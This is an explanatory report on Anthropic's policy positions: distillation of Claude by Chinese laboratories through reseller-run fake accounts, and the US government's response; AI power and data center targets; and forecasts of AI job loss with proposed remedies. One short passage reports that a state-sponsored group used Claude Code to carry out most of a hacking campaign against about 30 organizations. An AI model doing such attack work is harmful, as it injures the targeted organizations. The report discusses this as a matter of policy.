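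Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It says the laboratories bought access from resellers, who spread the requests over large networks of fake accounts and replaced any account that Anthropic closed. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

Distillation is hard to spot from a single account. In the Alibaba campaign, accounts averaged about 1,150 exchanges over 45 days, or roughly 26 a day, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across many accounts, such as shared payment methods or thousands of similar prompts about one narrow skill. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched almost half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

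Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses and data attached to the requests. It says it traced this data to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. Outsiders cannot check the records, but OpenAI has made similar accusations, and the US government later named all four companies.

### Washington's response

The government reacted quickly at first. On April 15, 2026, Republican Bill Huizenga introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in the House. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later and that OSTP issued its memo the next day. The bill would require the government to investigate distillation of closed American models and to publish a list of the companies responsible. According to FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, officials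 could then put those companies on the Entity List or impose sanctions.

The memo directed agencies to share intelligence, help developers improve their defenses, and look for ways to hold foreign companies accountable. The Next Web points out that it was only a policy statement and announced no sanctions. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the American think tank IAPS, recommends that the government add specific penalties and address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

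In May Anthropic asked for a law stating clearly that "distillation attacks" are illegal, and for measures that would make it easier for American laboratories to share technical information about these attacks with each other and with the government. Osmonbekov (2026) notes that export controls do not cover distillation. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) argues that the laws on hacking and trade secrets are probably not enough against large state-backed campaigns, but it also recommends changing Huizenga's bill so that the bill does not discourage legitimate research.

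In a joint advisory published on September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the companies also used models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying that Beijing ordered them.

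The advisory also suggested that developers secretly give slightly altered answers to customers they suspect of distillation. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that innocent customers would sometimes get worse answers and have no way of knowing. The risk is real because resellers deliberately mix distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests.

Congress moved more slowly than the agencies. In October, members of both parties proposed a separate bill that would have the government develop guidance on distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). On November 15, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass Huizenga's bill.

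### Is distillation theft?

Distillation is a standard technique. Anthropic acknowledges that frontier laboratories use it on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and AsiaOne notes that it is not illegal. Anthropic objects to copying by competitors who use false accounts and break its terms of service. Those terms prohibit customers from training competing models without permission, and OpenAI has similar restrictions. But breaking a company's terms is not necessarily a crime, and Anthropic's request for a clearer law suggests that current law is unclear.

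American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a normal way to develop AI and said it was open to acting against genuine theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. After the September advisory, a Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the American campaign as a new round of technology controls.

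Critics can also point out that American AI companies face accusations similar to the ones they make. CyberScoop mentions lawsuits in which authors, artists and media organizations accuse these companies of illegally training models on their work. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers build products on Chinese open models, but this comparison is weak because the Chinese developers published those models for others to use. Still, distillation could shrink a democratic lead whether or not it is theft.

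### How much of China's progress does it explain?

The US official who described the Chengdu talks said Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

In July 2026 Anthropic's Chhabra said that the United States led by six to nine months and could have led by 12 to 18 months without distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). By these figures, distillation has halved the lead. But Anthropic wants tougher rules, and Chhabra's figure for the current lead is longer than most outside estimates. Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be if their developers had never used American ones.

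The number of exchanges does not settle the question either. The Shanghai researchers used only 5,000 answers, so a small, well-chosen set may be useful. Millions of exchanges may add little if they are repetitive. Anthropic's counts also leave out campaigns it has not detected and anything the companies took from other American models.

Some evidence suggests that distillation has a large effect. Anthropic quotes a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese laboratories use it to avoid building their own sources of training data. MiniMax also switched to a new Claude model within a day of its release, which suggests that access to the latest American models was important to it.

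Other evidence suggests that distillation cannot explain everything. In January 2025 Amodei attributed DeepSeek-V3's low cost to good engineering and the normal yearly fall in training costs. If he was right, distillation can account for little of that low cost. According to the September advisory, however, DeepSeek's famous cost figure leaves out the data it obtained by distillation.

Kimi K3, the Moonshot model that came closest to the American ones in July 2026, is another difficult case. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reported that a top White House official attributed this to distillation of Claude Fable 5. But Anthropic had released Fable 5 only in June, and the government shutdown then took it offline until July 1, so Moonshot had a few weeks at most to learn from it. Older models could have contributed more, and the advisory accuses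 Moonshot of distilling 18 American models.

Distillation probably helped most with the skills the companies targeted, such as coding, using software tools and working as agents. It explains less convincingly how they could train strong base models. If distillation matters as much as US officials think, the case for relying on chip controls alone is weaker, because a rival with fewer chips can stay close as long as it can buy answers from the leader's models.

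### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers

Until September 2025, Chinese companies could still buy Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic then tried to close this route by banning companies majority-owned by entities from China or other restricted regions.

Chhabra gave the Senate two reasons. The first was that Chinese law can compel these companies to share data and cooperate with the military and intelligence services, even through a foreign subsidiary. The second was that Anthropic did not want American AI to help Chinese platforms win customers around the world. He did not say how much revenue Anthropic had lost. Ordinary Chinese entrepreneurs and consumers were also harmed, which he blamed on the CCP's authoritarian system.

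The ban has not stopped Chinese laboratories from using Claude. The Alibaba campaign began about seven months later, and in July 2026 Chhabra said that Anthropic was closing millions of accounts used to help with distillation each week. A ban works against companies that give their real names, but much less well against those that buy access from resellers.

Anthropic has faced other kinds of misuse too. In September 2025, the month of the ban, it discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its programming tool, Claude Code, in a hacking campaign against about 30 organizations. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work by itself. Anthropic stopped the campaign, but only after the group had got Claude to attack real targets.

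The industry-wide ban that Chhabra asked Congress and the administration to consider would need much better identity checks, because even Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign during the June 2026 shutdown.

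## How much power and how many data centers does Anthropic want built?

In March 2025, Anthropic asked the White House to set a national target of 50 additional gigawatts of power for AI by 2027. The United States will probably miss that target, but it may have roughly 50 gigawatts in total for AI by 2028, the amount Anthropic said in a later report that the country needed. Anthropic has not said how many data centers it wants, but its forecasts imply a few very large ones for training models and many smaller ones for running them. The obstacles to building them are slow permits, a crowded grid and, since 2026, opposition from many voters.

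### How five gigawatts become fifty

One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. San Diego uses about 0.8 gigawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

Anthropic projected in March 2025 that by 2027, training a single frontier model would take networked computers drawing about five gigawatts. It did not show how it got from five to 50. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025), published that July, gives the steps:

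1. One training run will need a five-gigawatt data center in 2028.
2. A handful of American companies will each need about that much, which makes 20 to 25 gigawatts.
3. Running the finished models will take at least as much power as training them, which brings the total to roughly 50.

The result depends heavily on how many companies can afford to train at that scale. With three companies instead of four or five, the same calculation gives 30 gigawatts. Anthropic also checked the total against outside forecasts. RAND had projected that AI would need 117 gigawatts worldwide in 2028, and the United States used almost half of the world's data center power.

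Anthropic asked for less in its July report than it had in March. It now expected a training run to need two gigawatts in 2027 and not to need five until 2028. It also gave 50 gigawatts as the total for AI in 2028, whereas in March it had wanted that much added by 2027.

Goldman Sachs estimates that all American data centers drew 31 gigawatts in 2025, or 4.1% of the country's peak summer demand. Fifty gigawatts would be about 6.5% of that peak. Epoch AI calculates that all the AI chips sold worldwide as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts.

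### The bottlenecks and Anthropic's remedies

An AI project needs a data center, power plants and transmission lines, and each needs its own approvals. Anthropic expected a gigawatt-scale data center to take up to two years to build, so a site had to have permits by 2026 to open in 2028.

| Bottleneck | Usual delay | Anthropic's main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | Often years, for both local zoning and federal environmental review | Lease federal land to developers. Study the general environmental effects of data centers once, before anyone picks a site. |
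| Transmission lines | More than 10 years on average for new projects | Build short lines on federal land. Let the Energy Department act as a partner in a project, which can replace state approval. |
| Grid connection | 4–6 years for a power plant | Cut this to 2–3 years by reviewing requests in batches and favoring customers who use less power at peak times. |
| Equipment | About 3 years for American-made transformers and circuit breakers | Offer manufacturers loan guarantees. Build up government reserves. |

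Federal land matters most in this plan. A developer who builds there needs no state or local zoning permit but must go through a federal environmental review. The federal government can speed up that review, but it has little power over county zoning boards. Anthropic suggested putting data centers on military or Energy Department sites in the West, near public land where power companies could build solar and geothermal plants.

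Anthropic suggested that, as a last resort, the president could force utilities to connect AI training sites under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government give defense needs priority in the civilian economy. It argued that the executive branch could do nearly all of this without new powers from Congress, though it conceded that some steps would be politically difficult. Several of the steps save time by taking decisions away from states and towns, where residents have the best chance of stopping a project.

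### The comparison with China

According to Anthropic, China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States. Chinese construction permits typically take three to six months. Anthropic wants the US government to see how fast China can build, but it does not want to copy the Chinese system, in which officials often skirt environmental reviews.

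The 400 gigawatts covers China's whole economy, not just AI. Much of it, like much new American capacity, is wind and solar power, which on average produces far less than its rated capacity. The comparison shows that China is unlikely to run short of electricity for AI, but not that it will have more AI, because Anthropic itself says China lacks chips. The United States has the advantage in chips, but electricity limits how much of that advantage it can use.

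### Would AI companies move abroad?

Anthropic warned the White House that a power shortage could force American developers to delay research or move abroad. Some authoritarian governments were already offering cheap, abundant energy to attract them. If a company trained its models or stored their weights in such a country, its government could steal the weights or cut off the power, or threaten to do so to get what it wanted. At an energy summit in Pennsylvania that July, Anthropic said that the country that controls the energy for frontier AI will shape the future of democratic values.

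"Forced" is too strong, since a company short of power at home could also build in Canada or Norway. The argument makes a good case for keeping the most advanced models in democracies, but it doesn't show that all the data centers must be in the United States. Members of the coalition Amodei proposed in 2026 would share chips freely, so data centers in allied countries would serve the strategy too.

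### What the government did

The Action Plan and an executive order issued with it promised faster permits for data centers. The grid has been harder to change because regional operators, utilities and states control much of it.

In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees electricity sales and transmission between states, ordered regional grid operators to fix their rules for connecting data centers. The Department of Energy (2026) praised the orders, but *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that they stopped short of what the Trump administration had wanted.

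PJM, the country's largest grid operator, had planned to cut power at times to large customers that did not bring enough new generation to match their demand. FERC rejected most of the plan in October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland (2026), *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. The next month PJM proposed to study new power plants and large new customers together in a one-year review. Other operators proposed rules on flexible power use and on customers who supply their own capacity (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). These ideas resemble those in Anthropic's report, but most were still proposals in late 2026.

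### How much has the country built?

Goldman Sachs expects American data centers of every kind to draw 41 gigawatts in 2026 and 66 in 2027. The 2027 total would be 35 gigawatts higher than in 2025, while Anthropic wanted 50 more for AI alone. Installed capacity is higher than the power data centers draw, so the shortfall may be smaller than it looks. Estimates also vary with what they include. S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) gives 64 gigawatts for 2025, about twice Goldman Sachs's figure, and includes cryptocurrency mining.

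BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) predicts 118 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2030, 52% more than the firm predicted seven months earlier. Anthropic's July 2025 figure therefore looks realistic, though perhaps slightly early.

No site is close to five gigawatts. In November 2026, the largest site Epoch AI tracked was the Anthropic-Amazon one at New Carlisle, Indiana, which had just over one gigawatt for its computers, not counting cooling. The largest planned site, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 gigawatts in 2028, or about 2.7 with cooling. A five-gigawatt training run in 2028 would have to link several sites or use one that Epoch AI does not yet track.

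### Anthropic's own building plans

Anthropic has mostly rented computing power from Amazon, Google and other cloud companies. It now also leases chips directly and places them in data centers that partners run for it alone, an approach it calls "Anthropic Direct". The first of these data centers opened in 2026.

Hong (2026) reports in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* that by November, Anthropic had committed about $900.9 billion to computing and infrastructure, roughly half of it due before 2030. The deal in the title is for 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators, which should become available within two years. The Financial Times called it the largest direct investment in power equipment by an AI company.

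In July 2025 Anthropic wrote that solar power, batteries and geothermal energy might be the cheapest options for AI training over the next few years, though it wanted developers to be free to use any source. Its turn to gas suggests that speed has mattered more than cost, and it also carries financial risk. Global Data Center Hub (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* that some of the power and data center agreements run for 20 years and pass fuel costs on to Anthropic without a cap. Some of its chip leases last only five years.

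### Who pays for the electricity?

A data center can raise its neighbors' electricity bills in two ways. The utility may have to build new lines and substations and spread the cost over all its customers. The extra demand can also push up the market price of electricity. Willison, in *Covering electricity price increases from our data centers*, quotes a Bloomberg finding that wholesale power near data centers cost up to 267% more than five years earlier. That figure is the most extreme case, and data centers may not have caused all of the increase.

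In February 2026 Anthropic promised to cover the increases that its data centers cause. It made four commitments:

- **Grid upgrades:** Anthropic will pay 100% of the cost of the upgrades needed to connect its data centers.
- **New power:** It will work to bring new generation online to match its needs. Where it has not yet done so, it will estimate its effect on prices with utilities and outside experts, and cover that too.
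- **Peak demand:** It will invest in systems that cut its power use when the grid is under strain.
- **Communities:** It will create local jobs and limit environmental harm, for example by using cooling systems that need less water.

The promise on grid upgrades is easy to check, because a utility knows what a substation costs. The effect on market prices is much harder to measure, and Anthropic's bill would depend on an estimate that the company helps to make. Suppose a new data center raises the wholesale price by $1 per megawatt-hour in a region that uses 90 gigawatts on average. Customers there would pay nearly $800 million more a year, or twice that if the true effect were $2.

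The pledge is also weaker for rented capacity. Anthropic makes the commitments directly only for data centers it develops with partners for its own use. When it leases space in existing data centers, it says only that it is "exploring further ways" to deal with its effect on prices. Anthropic has rented most of its computing power so far, so the firmer commitments will matter more as Anthropic Direct grows.

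The Decoder notes that Microsoft and OpenAI had made similar promises in January, amid growing political pressure. In the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (March 2026), Trump called on AI companies to "build, bring, or buy" all the energy their data centers need and to pay its full cost.

### Local opposition

The pledges did not stop the backlash. In July 2026 New York imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centers. *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reports that the industry feared other Democratic states would follow. In November, Democrats who had promised to re-examine data center expansion won the governorships of Texas, Georgia and Ohio (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Democrat wins will slow data center construction*). Anthropic had chosen New York and Texas for the first sites in a $50 billion construction plan.

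In *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections*, Data Center Watch (2026) found that 35% of the governors elected in the midterms supported bans or moratoriums on data centers, including half of the Democrats and 8% of the Republicans. Among new members of Congress, 16% supported them and another 62% wanted regulation or conditions. In *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, Thomas (2026) expects pauses in some of the largest markets but not an end to the boom. He also expects fewer on-site gas plants in some states, which could be a problem for a company that has just bought 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators.

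Amodei agrees that AI companies should absorb the price increases. But he sees hostility to data centers as largely "a symbol or outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI", and thinks it will continue until society deals with those anxieties directly. Opposition grew after the companies made their pledges, which fits his view, but people may also have disbelieved the pledges or objected to noise, water use or a gas plant next door. If towns still refuse data centers once their bills stop rising, Amodei's explanation becomes more plausible, provided that noise and pollution aren't the reason.

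Another objection is that the data centers will contribute to climate change, which Anthropic's price pledge doesn't address. Worland (2026), in *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic’s IPO*, observes that the company is relying on gas for its new data centers but says little about what this means for the climate. If the 1.7 gigawatts of generators ran constantly and emitted 0.45 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, a typical figure for gas, they would emit about 6.7 million tonnes a year, roughly as much as 1.5 million American cars.

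### Does building fast fit with slowing AI?

Anthropic is committing hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power while Amodei asks the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities. The two can be compatible because data centers also run existing models and support safety research. When Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks in November 2026, it could still use its chips to serve customers. Under Anthropic Direct, the company also keeps some flexibility by securing buildings early and waiting to commit to most of the chips, which are the larger expense.

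Anthropic's finances still create pressure to go faster. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that the fixed commitments could reduce Anthropic's profit margins if demand slows. Better models are the obvious way to keep demand growing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, the process that most worries people who want a slowdown. The 50-gigawatt figure is also based on several companies training ever larger models at the same time. If they agreed to slow down, the country would need less power for training, but Anthropic has not published a lower estimate for that case.

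State moratoriums would slow American AI development in a way that Amodei does not want. They would hold back careful and careless developers alike without affecting China.

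## What does Anthropic say about job loss, and what does it propose?

In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. By late 2026 nothing on that scale had happened in the United States, although there were signs that young people were struggling to get hired for work that AI can do. Anthropic wants the government to track job losses more closely and to take stronger measures as unemployment rises. These would start with tools such as wage insurance and end, in the worst case, with something like a universal basic income, but very little of what Anthropic proposes is law.

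### The warning and its later versions

In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Amodei said he could imagine a country that had cured cancer and whose economy was growing by 10% a year while 20% of its people had no job. He wanted AI companies and the government to stop "sugar-coating" this.

In January 2026 Amodei repeated the figure for entry-level jobs, with the same range of years. Some people had overlooked the range and thought he was saying that AI was already displacing workers, and he agreed that it probably wasn't. In June 2026 he gave no numbers but wrote of a "decent possibility" that AI would cause significant and lasting job loss despite everyone's efforts, because it imitates human thinking so broadly.

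Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, sees a milder phase in between. In May 2026 Amodei said that when AI does 90% of a job, people do the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. But in January he had described this effect as a stage that ends once machines can do the last 10% too, so his view may have changed less than it seems.

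The original version is the easiest to check. It covers May 2026 to May 2030, and unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026.

### Why AI may differ from earlier machines

Amodei starts with the history of farming. Better plows made farmers more productive, and their wages rose. Threshing machines then took over part of the work, and farmers concentrated on the rest. When machines could do almost everything, farm employment collapsed, but people moved to factories and later to offices. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and only a few percent do now.

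Amodei would "bet pretty strongly" against AI following the same course. He gives four reasons:

- **Speed:** AI is improving faster than people can change careers. He accepts that speed alone would make the transition more painful without making the job losses permanent.
- **Breadth:** A graduate who cannot find work in finance would normally try consulting or law, which require similar abilities. AI may disrupt all three at once.
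- **Ability:** AI has advanced from mediocre to very strong programming, and he sees the same progression in other office work. It may therefore displace less able people first, whatever their profession, and retraining would not help them much.
- **Gaps:** Earlier machines left people something to do, such as loading the raw material. AI developers find out what their models do badly and train the next ones to do it better, often within months.

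The second reason is the most important. Economists call the assumption that the amount of work is fixed the "lump of labor" fallacy. Amodei agrees that a growing economy creates new jobs, but he worries that AI will be able to do those too.

Some economists reply that comparative advantage protects people even if AI is better at everything. Suppose an AI system is 1,000 times as productive as a person at legal research but only 100 times as productive at interviewing clients. It makes sense to use the AI for research and people for interviews. Amodei answers that when AI is this much more productive, even a small cost of dealing with a human can outweigh what the human adds, and that people who did find work might earn very little. The protection also depends on AI being scarce. If a company can run another copy for less than a living wage, it can use AI for both research and interviews.

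He answers other objections more briefly. Many companies will take years to adopt AI, which is why his range extends to five years, but startups with few employees may displace the slow ones. Physical work is safer for now, though AI could speed up robotics. He is less sure about jobs that need a human touch, but points out that some people already find AI more patient than a therapist.

Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, is more cautious about what AI can replace. In July 2026 he wrote that there is no occupation in the Labor Department's catalogue in which Claude handles all the tasks, and that people who know their field well get better results from it. McCrory was describing current models, while Amodei predicts that developers will close the gaps. If Amodei is right, Claude should soon be able to do every task in some occupations.

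### What the labor data show

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month through June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could automate, then measured how employment had changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

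Employment in the sample rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

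Several details suggest that AI is a cause. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and employment is flat or rising where they use it to assist with the work. The gap also remains when technology firms are excluded, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But it shrinks when Brynjolfsson and his co-authors account for education, and some of the trends began before ChatGPT. It is also larger in the ADP data, which overrepresent big firms, than in national surveys. The researchers present the result as an early indicator and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

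*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no comparable damage. It used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, to study graduates aged 22 to 25 who had left school with a bachelor's degree. It focused on June, July and August 2026, because new graduates look for work then and 2026 might be the first year in which enough employers used AI to affect them. Unemployment was no higher than the usual summer peak and did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking or had not yet started raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase in 2026.

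Both studies could be right. A graduate who cannot find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop reduces employment in exposed occupations without adding to unemployment. The growth in less exposed jobs for young people fits this explanation. The household survey also includes far fewer young workers than the payroll data, so it could miss a modest effect.

Studies of unemployment by occupation also disagree. Kaymak (2026), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* that unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young, because people were taking longer to find work. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, used a different measure of exposure and found that unemployment rose by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the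 least exposed. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the Budget Lab at Yale found no clear link between AI use and employment in October.

Where AI has affected jobs, it seems to have done so through hiring. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) calculate in *Aggregate or Structural?* that workers less exposed to AI account for about half of the fall since mid-2023 in the rate at which unemployed Americans find jobs. They call AI exposure an important factor but not the dominant one.

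None of this is close to what Amodei warned of. If the gap for young workers kept widening at the past year's pace, about four points in eleven months, it would reach roughly 36% by May 2030. That would be a serious problem for a generation of graduates, but it is still less than the half he warned of, and AI may not be responsible for all of it. Amodei expects the pace to increase, so a steady trend would be evidence against his forecast.

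### The Economic Index and its limits

Anthropic regularly publishes its own data on what people use Claude for, in the Anthropic Economic Index. The index matches requests to tasks in the Labor Department's catalogue of occupations. It also separates automation, in which Claude does the task, from augmentation, in which Claude and the user work on it together. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues used this distinction for one of their main findings. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that users were handing whole tasks to Claude more often.

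The index covers only one company's product. The March 2025 release left out businesses that connect Claude to their own software, but later releases included them, so the releases are hard to compare. Its main limitation is that it does not record how employers respond to the work Claude does. A company that automates half of its accountants' tasks might dismiss some accountants or take on more clients. TechEquity's *AI & Jobs*, a review of 28 widely cited studies, concludes that data from AI companies is not enough without evidence from workers and the businesses that adopt AI. Anthropic agrees that one company's data "cannot tell the whole story".

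McCrory combined Anthropic's usage data with government unemployment figures. He found that workers whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates had not fared worse than others, though hiring of young people had slowed in jobs exposed to AI. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably by mid-2027. If he is right, unemployment could reach Amodei's 10–20% only in the last three years of the period Amodei's forecast covers.

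### What Anthropic proposes

In March 2025, Anthropic asked only for better information, mainly new questions about AI in official surveys and a study of the tax base. Its *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (October 2025) collected nine ideas from outside economists and policy experts for responding to mild, moderate and severe disruption. Anthropic did not endorse them all.

The company made its own recommendations in June 2026. In its *Economic Policy Framework*, Anthropic (2026) ties each set of measures to the unemployment rate:

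| Unemployment | Situation | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Normal overall, but workers have to change jobs faster | Capital accounts for everyone, wage insurance, tax credits for keeping staff, training grants, easier licensing |
| About 10% | As bad as a severe recession | Automatic extensions of unemployment insurance, help for the hardest-hit industries, monthly payments for people without other support, rules to slow displacement |
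| Above historical peaks | Mass unemployment while the economy produces record output | Long-term income support, new taxes on capital or AI, public investment in jobs such as care and teaching |

Before any of this, Anthropic wants more money for the statistical agencies and a small government unit to watch how AI affects each industry. AI companies, including Anthropic, and the firms that use their products would have to report on how they deploy AI and what happens to their workers. States would also replace the old computer systems that took months to deliver emergency unemployment benefits during the pandemic.

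If unemployment reached around 10%, Anthropic would support regulations and incentives that limit how fast individual firms replace workers. It insists that these measures apply to every firm, since a firm that held back alone would lose business to the others.

The unemployment rate is a poor trigger for aid with the problem that has appeared so far, because a fall in hiring of 22-year-olds barely changes the national rate. Wage insurance and tax credits for keeping staff do nothing for someone who has never had a job, and unemployment insurance usually doesn't cover them either. The monthly payments Anthropic proposes would, but it lists them among the measures for 10% unemployment. It does say governments should also watch wages, underemployment and the number of people in the labor force.

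### A wage-insurance example

Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. Amodei describes the simplest version, in which the government makes up the whole difference. If a bookkeeper loses a job that paid $60,000 and finds one that pays $45,000, the government adds $15,000 a year. But she has no financial reason to look for a job at $50,000, because her payment would shrink by the $5,000 she gained in salary.

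Anthropic's framework caps the payments and limits how long they last, but gives no amounts. Suppose the government pays half the difference for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000 in total:

1. Half of $15,000 is $7,500, so she has $52,500 in the first year.
2. Only $2,500 remains under the limit, so she has $47,500 in the second year.
3. After that she lives on her salary of $45,000, or more if she has been promoted.

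The government gets some of its money back if the offer persuades her to start sooner. If she would otherwise have spent another 13 weeks on unemployment benefits of $450 a week, it saves $5,850. It also collects about $2,250 in tax, which is 20% of three months' pay, so it recovers $8,100 of the $10,000. But it saves nothing on people who would have taken the lower-paid job immediately anyway. The cost of the program therefore depends on how many people start work sooner because of the offer, which may be why the evidence is mixed. Anthropic cites an American study in which wage insurance paid for itself, and less encouraging results from Canada and Germany.

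### Training and retention

The October 2025 paper described a plan from the think tank American Compass to pay employers about $10,000 a year for each trainee. It also raised the idea of changing the tax code, which lets businesses deduct the cost of an AI system immediately but restricts deductions for training. By June 2026 Anthropic also wanted tax credits for companies that move workers into substantially different roles when they adopt AI. It concedes that such credits can keep unproductive firms in business and attract fraud.

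Retraining has a weak record. Anthropic reviewed 56 randomized American studies and found that offering someone a training place raised the chance of employment by two to three percentage points and earnings by about $1,000 a year, at a cost of about $13,000 per offer. A hundred offers would therefore cost $1.3 million and put two or three more people in work, although the government would recover more than half the money. Programs tied to specific employers have done better. The October paper also mentioned a proposal to spend about $700 million a year at first on supporting displaced workers. At $13,000 each, that would pay for about 54,000 training places a year, while recession-level unemployment would affect millions of people.

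### Who would pay?

In 2025 Amodei suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of the revenue AI companies earn when people use their models, and added that this was obviously not in his economic interest. Axios wrote that the tax could raise trillions of dollars, but raising $1 trillion in a year would take about $33 trillion in revenue, roughly the size of the US economy. A 3% tax could support retraining or wage insurance, but it could not finance a basic income for everyone.

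Anthropic expects the existing tax system to weaken just as spending rises, because the United States taxes wages more heavily than income from capital. If the rates were 30% and 15%, and wages fell from $60 to $40 of every $100 of income, tax revenue would fall from $24 to $21. The economy would have to grow by about 14% to make up the difference, before paying for any extra support. Amodei thinks AI could produce that much growth within a year or two, but revenue would fall short if the growth came later than the job losses.

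The framework therefore lists a higher capital gains tax, broad consumption taxes and levies on AI use as possible sources of money. It lists basic income, public wealth funds and shares in AI companies as ways to distribute it. Amodei mentioned several of these in his June essay, but the company wrote that it was "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for mass unemployment.

Capital accounts come first in the framework because they need time to grow. An account that starts with $1,000 and earns 7% a year holds only about $1,400 after five years. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts would do little for anyone who loses a job soon.

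### Job losses and the competition with China

In its May 2026 paper on China, Anthropic listed "resilience", meaning political stability through the economic transition, as one of four fronts of competition. It explained this choice only briefly, saying that stability, cohesion and good policymaking would be a critical advantage and that countries without them would be vulnerable.

Amodei told Axios that democracy depends on the leverage that ordinary people have because the economy needs their work. If the economy stops needing them, they may lose influence over their governments too. A democracy with millions of angry unemployed people might also turn against AI. Voters have already begun to block data centers, and they could demand limits on the use of AI at work, which would slow its adoption in the country. Chip controls and model testing would also be harder to maintain through years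 of political crisis.

China would also have to deal with job losses. Its leaders do not face competitive elections, which may let them ignore discontent longer but also gives them less warning of it. Anthropic does not compare how well the two countries would cope.

### The objections

Many economists expect the labor market to adapt. In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, Berger (2026) predicts a long series of painful changes, some of them sudden, but not mass unemployment that lasts longer than the slump of 2009–13. He also asks what an economy with rapid growth and mass unemployment would do with everything it produced. The economic scenarios Anthropic published in September don't address this question. Fortune (2026) points out that they calculate output from productivity alone, without accounting for whether people who have lost their income could buy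 the goods. Including this effect could make the scenarios worse, because falling demand destroys more jobs.

Berger expects the changes to take years, probably decades, whereas Amodei thinks AI able to do most jobs may be very close. If AI improves slowly, Berger is likely to be right, because workers will have time to move to other work. If it soon matches people at nearly everything, past recoveries are a much weaker guide to what will happen.

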